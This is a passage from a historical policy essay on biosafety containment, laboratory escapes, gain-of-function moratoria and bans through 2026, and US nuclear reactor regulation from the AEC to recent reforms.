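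The standards also did not always reassure the neighbours. Boston University finished building a BSL-4 laboratory in a dense part of the city in 2008. Residents sued and protested, and the university did not receive the city's permission for BSL-4 research until late 2017. Local rules had settled a dispute for biotechnology firms across the river in Cambridge, but a federal design standard did not settle the one in Boston.

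No one was responsible for the total number of high-containment laboratories. Each agency judged its own needs, and the GAO found no assessment of how many laboratories the country required. It asked the National Security Advisor to assign that responsibility to one body. The National Security Staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". The White House science office then disputed both that the number of laboratories had grown and that growth had raised the overall risk.

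The GAO defended its claim that risk had increased by arguing that a growing number of laboratories can have more accidents in total even if each one becomes safer. Based on registrations, the chance of an accident in each BSL-3 laboratory would have had to fall by about 70% between 2004 and 2008 to keep the expected number of accidents level. The GAO did not say how large the increase in risk was, and it could not have calculated this from a list of registrations.

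King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023), produced with George Mason University, found 51 BSL-4 laboratories operating at the start of 2023, three under construction and 15 planned. The total of 69 in 27 countries was up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with about 25 a decade before, though the 51 already operating may be the fairer comparison. More than 60% of the laboratories belong to government public health bodies, and fewer than 20% are primarily for defence. The anthrax letters and the 2003 SARS epidemic encouraged the first wave of building, and after COVID-19 began, nine countries announced plans for 12 more laboratories. About three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories are in or near cities, where an escaped pathogen could do the most harm.

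The same researchers found that countries had not strengthened oversight as they built high-containment laboratories. Only one of the 27 countries had comprehensive legislation on dual-use research, meaning work whose results could be used to cause harm as well as to prevent it.

### What escaped

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox, which had just disappeared from the wild. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, the last known death from the disease, and the head of the laboratory killed himself. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but experts have since disputed this, and how it reached her is still unknown.

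Health officials responded to her death by reducing the number of laboratories that held smallpox virus as well as the risk at each. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already pressing governments to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s the number of laboratories officially holding the virus had fallen from dozens to two, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Research was easier to constrain in this case because eradication had left very few reasons to study smallpox.

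SARS escaped from laboratories at least three times within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. A graduate student in Singapore caught it in September 2003 from a West Nile virus sample contaminated with the SARS virus. A researcher in Taipei infected himself that December while cleaning up spilled waste in a BSL-4 laboratory. Workers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill in the spring of 2004, apparently after handling virus that colleagues believed they had killed. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother.

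The American incidents of 2014 caused no illness but embarrassed the institutions that wrote the manual. In June the CDC admitted that its staff had sent live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead to laboratories with lower containment, and dozens of employees had to take precautions against infection. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room on the NIH campus, three decades after the remaining stocks had supposedly been moved to the two official stores. The CDC then disclosed that it had shipped a mild strain of influenza contaminated with a deadly one. It stopped sending out high-hazard biological materials on 11 July, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

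In both Beijing and Atlanta, the walls and airflow worked as designed. The pathogen got out because someone had reclassified it as harmless, so the rules of the higher containment level no longer applied to it. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reported that nobody knew how many times this kind of failure had happened between 2003 and 2015.

Other failures involved buildings. When a new CDC laboratory in Atlanta designed for BSL-4 lost power, investigators found that construction workers next door had earlier cut a buried grounding cable without anyone noticing. No microbe escaped, but the local building code had not required anyone to check the cable, and no national code for such laboratories existed. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking drain at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms.

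All these accidents were small compared with a pandemic, with the possible exception of the H1N1 influenza that spread around the world in 1977. That virus was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. The WHO's advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards animals but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. American intelligence agencies are divided, and the CIA leans towards a laboratory origin with low confidence.

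### How often accidents happen

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published the best-known estimate in 2014. They started from the American record for select agents from 2004 to 2010, when four workers became infected over about 2,000 laboratory-years at BSL-3, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They then assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a new, transmissible influenza would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory doing this work a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% per year of starting a pandemic. Because a pandemic could kill many millions, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

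Almost every number in this calculation is open to argument. Four infections is a small sample, and most select agents behave very differently from influenza. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did some of the experiments, replied that his laboratory had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and a different record, and that its risk was many orders of magnitude lower.

The denominator is also uncertain. The GAO's figures for 2004 to 2008 add up to 4,821 laboratory-years if each registered room or suite counts as a laboratory, but 1,077 if each institution counts once. The same number of accidents could therefore give estimated rates that differ more than fourfold.

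Under-reporting has the opposite effect. The register relies on institutions to report themselves, and some do not. Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's infection with *Brucella* bacteria in 2006, and the CDC learned of it only after an outside group obtained the university's records. A separate rule requires institutions to tell the NIH immediately about even a possible exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 (NIH, 2026), but it applies only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions the NIH supports. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing the nearly fifty-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. That would widen the duty to report but would not supply the missing figures for past years.

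### Pauses and permissions

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains could become dangerous and to design vaccines and treatments. Much of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute is about a few experiments that might produce a virus capable of starting a pandemic.

It began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, separately produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose response to influenza most resembles ours. Both had NIH funding and worked in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions, which virologists call BSL-3+ or enhanced BSL-3.

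No official standard defined BSL-3+. King's College London found 57 laboratories that used the label, but almost no national guidance and no international guidance on what it meant, and little or no research showing that the extra measures were enough. It wrote in its summary, "Additional precautions are tagged on to BSL3 labs to enable riskier research". This is the clearest sign that containment served to permit dangerous research. Laboratories added precautions to the third biosafety level, when officials could have concluded that the experiments did not fit any of the four levels and refused to allow them.

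No one reviewed the ferret experiments for pandemic risk before they took place. The first official dispute was over publication. An advisory board to the US government asked the journals to leave out the details, then reversed its recommendation, and both papers appeared in 2012.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on such work, but it lasted a year. In January 2013 they declared it over in countries that had settled their safety conditions. American-funded researchers waited a few weeks longer for the government's new funding criteria. As at Asilomar, researchers resumed the work once the conditions for it were set.

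In October 2014, after that summer's accidents, the White House ordered the next halt, suspending funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus. The NIH initially halted 21 projects and then exempted ten. The other eleven went without federal money for this work for three years. The pause did not bind researchers with other funding.

The pause on federal funding ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. Before funding a study expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, the NIH was to refer it to a department panel, which weighed benefits against risks. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Its first approvals, in 2018, let Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories resume work on H5N1.

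Those three reviews may mean that very few proposals were dangerous enough to need review, or that the NIH referred very few of those that were. Outsiders could not tell which, because the NIH decided which grants met the definition and did not publish the ones it considered but did not refer. In practice the framework cleared the work, and it only partly met LeRoy Walters's condition that oversight be separate from funding, because the panel was outside the NIH but reviewed only the proposals the NIH sent.

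In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025, that widened the range of pathogens and experiments subject to review and gave universities more responsibility for identifying them. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy and, until one was in place, suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The order stopped work regardless of the laboratory's biosafety level.

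The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), did not come until July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for any work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatments or vaccines, a new range of hosts, and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

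The definition depends on what an experiment might produce, so a better laboratory does not make a prohibited experiment permissible. The policy also requires researchers who find that their work may meet the definition to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who do not can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban leaves considerable room for research to continue. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes can still receive funding if an independent panel confirms that it falls short of the definition. Researchers first judge their own proposals, though the panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they answered no. The funding agencies set up the panel and make the final decision. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require a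 new law.

The system was still unfinished in autumn 2026. The policy gave agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own guidance, but Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported a mid-November start. The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the guidance and the review panel exist.

### Safer rooms or fewer experiments

Many microbiologists think the ban solves the wrong problem. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, interviewed for CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, argued for investment in facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps to detect and treat disease. His argument is strong for ordinary pathogen research. Scientists cannot develop a treatment for Ebola without handling the virus,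 which is already in the world, and a worker who catches it is unlikely to start an epidemic in a city with good hospitals. Containment makes that work possible, and the harm from accidents has so far been low.

Lipsitch and other critics object to a small number of high-containment experiments. They argue that these create a danger that did not exist before, and that an accident with the product would harm people all over the world who never agreed to the risk. Better containment makes an escape less likely, but it cannot reduce the harm if one happens or stop someone else from repeating the published method. Lipsitch thinks scientists could learn most of what they need by safer means, such as studying natural strains that already infect people, testing individual viral proteins or using strains that cannot spread. Fouchier and Kawaoka answered that only tests of a whole virus in a living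 animal can show whether a set of mutations makes it transmissible, and that officials can use the result to decide which bird outbreaks to worry about.

The disagreement is therefore more about the value of the experiments than the quality of the laboratories, and so far the practical benefit looks modest. Health agencies have used the ferret mutations to judge new bird flu strains, but they also have other evidence, including how the strains spread among animals and whether people are catching them. If the benefit is small and other methods supply part of it, even a 0.01% annual chance of a pandemic is too high. If Fouchier's much lower figure is right, the same benefit could justify the work. Too few accidents have happened to tell which figure is right.

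The critics who won the ban think its effect depends on how its terms are defined. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for a group that campaigns against such experiments, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) thinks the ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas. The earlier framework also promised case-by-case review, and it approved work at both laboratories.

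## Did "acceptable risk" regulation promote nuclear power or hold it back?

Since 1954, American regulators have asked whether each proposed nuclear plant would be safe enough, and have licensed those that passed. They never wrote a list of forbidden reactors like the list of forbidden pathogen experiments. Until about 1971, this licensing helped a reluctant industry start building. After that it took more and more of utilities' time and money, and from 1978 they ordered no new reactors for thirty years. Historians, engineers and the industry still disagree about how far regulation caused the halt.

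### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of America's nuclear weapons in 1947, when the law also gave the government a monopoly on reactors. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies, and the same act told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work. He is frank about the AEC's failings, though gentler with its staff than with some of its opponents.

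U.S. officials promoted nuclear power because they feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union and wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The country did not urgently need the electricity. Companies were more cautious because reactors would cost far more than coal plants, nobody expected quick profits, and an accident might ruin the owner. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) therefore offered free research in its own laboratories, waived fuel charges for seven years, and tried to write safety rules that would not deter companies. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, lists promoter, subsidizer, inspector and enforcer among the roles the AEC played at once.

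The law required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress did not say how much protection was adequate. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and Walker, describes how the AEC constantly tried to meet this standard without slowing the industry's growth. With almost no operating record to go on, the agency judged each application separately. To get a construction permit, a company needed only to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant "without undue risk" to the public. It could settle the remaining safety questions during construction, then apply for an operating licence once the plant was finished. The chairman of the AEC's committee of outside experts told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

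This arrangement let companies commit money before the science was complete. By the time the AEC made its final decision, the owner would already have spent most of the money.

That year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts concluded that they did not have enough information to say it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman had already accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking. The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The commissioners also refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. Labour unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld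 the permit in 1961. Five years later a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

The AEC did have numerical limits for the small amounts of radiation that plants give off every day. It took them from a committee of radiation specialists, who in 1934 had recommended a "tolerance dose", believing that anything below it was generally harmless. After genetics experiments showed that even small doses could damage reproductive cells, the committee changed the term to "maximum permissible dose" and defined it so that the remaining risk would be "readily acceptable to the average individual".

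These limits hardly constrained plants. In 1968 most released less than 3% of the permitted amount into water and less than 1% into the air. But in 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. Gofman called this "legalized murder", and Beck later made a similar complaint about permitted levels in general. The AEC replied, correctly, that the whole population could not receive the dose it allowed at a plant's fence, but in 1971 it proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold anyway. The industry protested, although most plants were already close to the new level.

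### Which accidents counted

Early reactor experts relied on distance to protect people from accidents. The AEC's first safety committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, proposed that the radius of empty land around a reactor, in miles, be 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). A military reactor of 250,000 kilowatts therefore needed a radius of 5 miles.

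A modern plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat. Teller's formula would require empty land for about 17 miles in every direction, or more than 900 square miles, and few utilities could have found that much near their customers. The rule would have severely constrained the industry, but it proved unworkable even for the government's remote weapons reactors, and the AEC did not apply it to commercial plants. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, Weinberg still listed greater isolation of reactors among six conditions for an acceptable nuclear future in *Nuclear energy*.

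Engineers began to rely on a plant's design, rather than its distance from people, to protect the public. The AEC had them identify plausible accidents and show that the plant could cope with each. It called these "maximum credible accidents", and they are now known as *design-basis accidents*. The standard example was a break in one of the largest pipes carrying cooling water. Another was a control rod, which slows the nuclear reaction, shooting out of the core. Losing power from the grid counted as credible, but a meteor strike did not. Designers then added equipment to handle these accidents, such as emergency pumps and backup power, and put a thick containment building around the reactor in case everything else failed.

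This method made safety a finite task for investors, because a company knew which accidents it had to deal with and could price the equipment. But the list of accidents could easily leave out several small failures happening at once, or a mistake by a confused operator, and the engineers who drew it up could not calculate how likely these were.

### The insurance problem

The companies did not trust the engineers' judgement enough to risk everything on it. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. In 1957 a manager at General Electric told Congress that without government insurance his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois, which was already under construction. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said that without that insurance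 it would finish its plant at Indian Point but not load the fuel.

Congress wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report known as WASH-740. Its analysts assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that the AEC polled experts, some of whom refused to give a number, and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million for each year a reactor ran. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

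In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million for an accident on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million limit rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The $560 million total was 8% of Brookhaven's estimate of property damage alone. The act also capped the companies' liability, so victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for the rest. Walker considers the act a safety measure in effect, since it guaranteed some compensation, but "largely promotional in motivation". Anderson also attached reforms that the AEC disliked, which made outside experts' reports on licence applications public and required the AEC to hold a hearing on each reactor.

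Investors said in advance that they would not proceed without the insurance, and they proceeded after Congress provided it. This is unusually strong evidence that a safety regime enabled a technology, although the investors had a reason to exaggerate and General Electric might have finished Dresden anyway. WASH-740 helped the investors by showing Congress why they needed insurance, but it later became opponents' favourite source of figures, and an AEC chairman called it an "albatross around our necks".

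The AEC's regime removed an obstacle to nuclear power, but insurance and easy permits did not create a market by themselves. In 1962 only fourteen reactors were running or under construction, and interest was flagging. The boom began after 1963, when General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse copied the offer, and together they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such deals. The low prices attracted utilities, which were also worried about the cost of cleaning up coal smoke. They bought 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

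### Larger reactors, weaker guarantees

The new plants were much bigger than anything in operation. Between 1963, when Oyster Creek was ordered, and 1969, when it started up, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while their caseload grew about sevenfold.

Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material inside it keeps decaying. According to Weinberg, a week after shutdown, a reactor that supplied a million kilowatts of electricity gives off about 8,500 kilowatts of heat, which has to be removed. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realized that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed, the molten core might burn through the containment. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the core would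 melt downward, as if toward China.

The AEC could have insisted on stronger containment or smaller reactors. Some of its advisers wanted stronger containment, but a task force settled on making emergency cooling so reliable that no core would melt. The agency's 1965 draft design rules had required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, saw that experts could no longer say that even the worst accident would release nothing. They now had to argue that a disaster was possible but so unlikely that people should still call reactors safe.

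Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling, and in late 1970 and early 1971 engineers in Idaho tested it on a model core nine inches long. Steam blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, whose core is twelve feet long, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the news from the public and even from its congressional oversight committee because it feared licensing delays. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that made some plants run cooler and so produce less power.

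The news came out anyway, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier, attacked the interim rules as vague. Other critics demanded that the AEC stop licensing plants. The AEC held hearings, hoping to settle the question for every plant at once. They began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. The hearings' larger effect was to damage the agency's reputation, because its own scientists shared some of the critics' doubts and opponents accused it of silencing a staff witness who disagreed.

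Meanwhile the AEC had lost a court case over environmental reviews. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC feared longer reviews, so it decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and have its licensing boards discuss environmental issues only if someone raised them. In July 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, said that the AEC's interpretation of the law made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, declined to appeal. He told the industry that the agency would act as a "referee" and no longer fight the industry's political battles.

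In 1974 Congress split the AEC in two. Research and promotion went to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted the separation. Critics said that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it was also promoting. President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, hoped that a specialized agency would license plants faster.

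### Calculating the odds

Once regulators were defending reactors on the grounds that deadly accidents were improbable, they needed to know the probability. Their early estimates were embarrassing. In the mid-1960s, one contractor concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC published neither estimate. General Electric later put the odds of one type of accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called that figure nonsense.

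In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to do better. His team developed *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

Analysts begin with something that might start an accident, such as a small leak of cooling water. They then list the safety systems that should respond, in order, and draw an *event tree* that branches at each system according to whether it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has such a leak once in 100 years, that emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment fails in 1 of every 10 accidents that damage the core. Multiplying the numbers along each branch gives the chance of each outcome.

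| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | A leak, but the core is intact | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Fails | Holds | Core damage, with the radioactivity kept inside | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00009 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage and a large release | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 |

The chance of core damage is the sum of the last two rows, 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

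Analysts get the 1-in-100 figure for the cooling from a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works back through the pumps, valves and switches that could cause it. If the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 1 time in 10, both will fail 1 time in 100, provided they fail independently. If there is also a 1-in-50 chance that a mechanic has left the valves shut on both, the cooling fails about 3 times in 100, and the chance of core damage triples. Analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can think of, which leaves out any accident nobody thought of. They then add the results and estimate how many people each kind of release would harm.

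### What the Rasmussen report got wrong and right

Some AEC leaders wanted the study for public relations. The agency's general manager hoped it would "bury" WASH-740, and a section comparing nuclear power with everyday dangers became the executive summary. The NRC published the final report, *The Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in October 1975. Its summary concluded that nuclear power posed very small risks compared with fires, air crashes, earthquakes or hurricanes. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's last chairman, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

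In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that this gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. They praised the method and said it had made the study of reactor safety more rational. But they found that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainties, assumed unrealistically smooth evacuations, and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The team had studied only two reactors, and only at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Newspapers reported that it had disowned the whole study, though in its statement the NRC still credited the report with important insights.

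Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and let cooling water escape. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped.

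The AEC's design-basis approach had focused on large pipe breaks. WASH-1400 found that small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause contributed more to the risk, and that the containment would usually hold. It also put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, when most experts had been saying one in a million and Rasmussen himself had expected something close to that. His team did not foresee the exact sequence at Three Mile Island, including operators switching off pumps they needed, but a regulator who took the main report seriously would have worried about that kind of accident. The NRC erred by endorsing the report's reassuring summary ahead of its disturbing findings.

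Such calculations still depend heavily on who makes them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first rated Watts Bar about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, then recalculated and rated it only twice as likely. The method is good for finding a plant's weakest points but much less reliable for showing that the plant is safe enough.

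### What stopped the orders

The halt in new reactor construction began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, and they never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978.

Nuclear plants had become much more expensive to build. Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or about $220 per kilowatt, and took four years from its application in 1956 to its operating licence. Seabrook in New Hampshire cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or about $5,200 per kilowatt, and took 17 years, until 1990. Prices in general rose a little over fourfold between the two dates, so the real cost per kilowatt rose about fivefold, even though larger plants were supposed to be cheaper per kilowatt. Seabrook is an extreme case, but plants of its generation generally cost much more than the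 early ones.

Regulation caused some of this. The average construction permit review grew from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and after Three Mile Island the NRC required changes at plants already in operation or half built. In 1994 a report for an industry group accused the NRC of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". But many of the new requirements fixed problems that the boom had created, when manufacturers sold reactors five times as large as any they had run. If the AEC had demanded stronger designs in 1966, the early plants would have cost more, and utilities would probably have ordered fewer of them.

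Opponents also delayed nuclear projects and helped stop some of them. The first widespread objections to reactors followed the controversy over fallout from nuclear weapons testing, and protests helped end projects in New York City and on the California coast in the early 1960s. After 1979 the NRC required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, which gave state governments a way to obstruct plants they opposed. New York refused to take part in planning for Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to operate it. When Massachusetts refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, the NRC changed its rule. It decided in 1988 to assume that officials would help in a real emergency, and it licensed the plant.

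Slower growth in demand for electricity also held nuclear power back. In the 1960s, Americans' use of electricity doubled about every ten years, and utilities ordered plants to match. After the oil embargo of 1973, demand grew much more slowly, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Nuclear regulation cannot explain the coal cancellations.

Later experience also suggests that licensing procedure was not the main obstacle. In 1989 the NRC replaced its two-step procedure with a single licence for construction and operation, which the industry had wanted for years. The first reactors finished under it, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original price. Vogtle does not settle whether the safety requirements themselves make reactors too expensive, because its builders were also working with an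 unfinished design and suppliers who had not built a reactor in decades.

The regime remained permissive toward plants that utilities still wanted. The NRC paused licensing after Three Mile Island but resumed in 1980, and granted full-power licences to more than forty reactors over the next nine years. It improved operator training and put at least two inspectors at every site, and the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC's severe accident policy allowed it to find an unfinished plant adequately safe without first examining that plant's vulnerability to such accidents. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power Is the Future*, an essay in favour of the technology, points out that American reactors generated three times as much electricity in 2005 as in 1979. Regulation seems to have raised the price of reactors when slower growth in demand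 had already made them hard to justify, and the slower growth probably did more to end the orders.

### A limit on each reactor

Three Mile Island also revived the old question of how safe was safe enough. In June 1986 the NRC adopted a policy on what *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) called "acceptable levels of risk". People near a plant were to "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The policy set two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of being killed in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

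About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first objective allowed about 5 deaths a year per 10 million neighbours. Roughly 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second allowed about 2 deaths a year per million.

The policy was not a regulation, and no plant could lose its licence merely for missing a goal. The NRC used the goals mainly to decide which new requirements were worth imposing on existing plants. It could weigh costs in those decisions, but a federal court ruled in 1987 that it could not weigh them when deciding what adequate protection required. In a preliminary version of the policy, the NRC had listed public confidence and a more predictable regulatory process among the benefits it expected.

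The goals also do not cover environmental harm, as the NRC acknowledges. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Radiation killed almost nobody, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A goal based only on deaths would miss nearly all of this harm.

Regulators used a third number, a limit on core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, as a benchmark. It was not one of the 1986 goals, though people often describe it as a legal requirement. In 1998 the NRC's outside advisers recommended making it a fundamental goal, but NRC staff later noted that there was still no safety goal for preventing core damage (NRC, 2000).

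The benchmark applies to each reactor separately. With 100 reactors that just meet it, the country should expect core damage once in 100 years on average, and with 1,000, once in 10 years. The 1986 goals don't limit total risk either. If a utility builds ten plants in ten different places, each neighbour's risk stays within the limit while ten times as many people bear it.

The NRC's predecessors knew this. The shelved 1960s calculation had already multiplied a per-reactor figure by 1,000 plants. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, estimated that about once a year, a reactor in a fleet of that size could fail to shut down when it needed to. But as with the high-containment laboratories that agencies paid for, nobody had the job of deciding how many reactors were acceptable in total. The NRC judged each reactor individually and left the number to the market.

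The record so far is worse than the benchmark. By the end of 2014, the world's reactors had run for 16,097 reactor-years and five had had core accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), according to a letter in Inference. That is about one per 3,200 reactor-years, or one per 5,400 if the three at Fukushima count as a single accident because one tsunami caused them all. The comparison is rough because the world's reactors include designs the NRC would never have licensed, such as Chernobyl's, and because the true rate is hard to estimate from so few accidents.

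### The new push to build

Since 2024 American politicians have tried to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more supportive of nuclear power. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut fees for companies proposing advanced reactors. It also told the NRC to change its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, commits the agency to "enabling" the safe use of the technology. In May 2025 President Trump went much further and ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. He set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, told the agency to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and called for nuclear capacity to quadruple by 2050. The final rules are due in November 2026.

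The order named artificial intelligence among the industries that new reactors would power. Data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 and now plans to restart. Critics, including the AI Now Institute, a research group sceptical of the AI industry, argue that the government is weakening nuclear safety to keep data centres supplied. Supporters of the changes answer that the old NRC ignored the harm caused by its own caution. When a utility does not build a reactor, it often burns coal or gas instead, and the pollution kills people every year even without an accident. Neither the licensing rules nor the safety goals count those deaths.

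Four hundred reactors that just met the old benchmark would produce core damage about once every 25 years. Manufacturers say their new designs are at least a hundred times better, so a fleet of the same size would produce it at most once every 2,500 years. If they are right, the country could build the larger fleet and still have a lower total risk than it has now. But these figures come from event trees and fault trees, and confirming them would take generations of operating experience, as Wellock says of a similar target that the AEC's staff set around 1970.

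## Did "clean" hydrogen bombs and underground testing prolong nuclear weapons testing?

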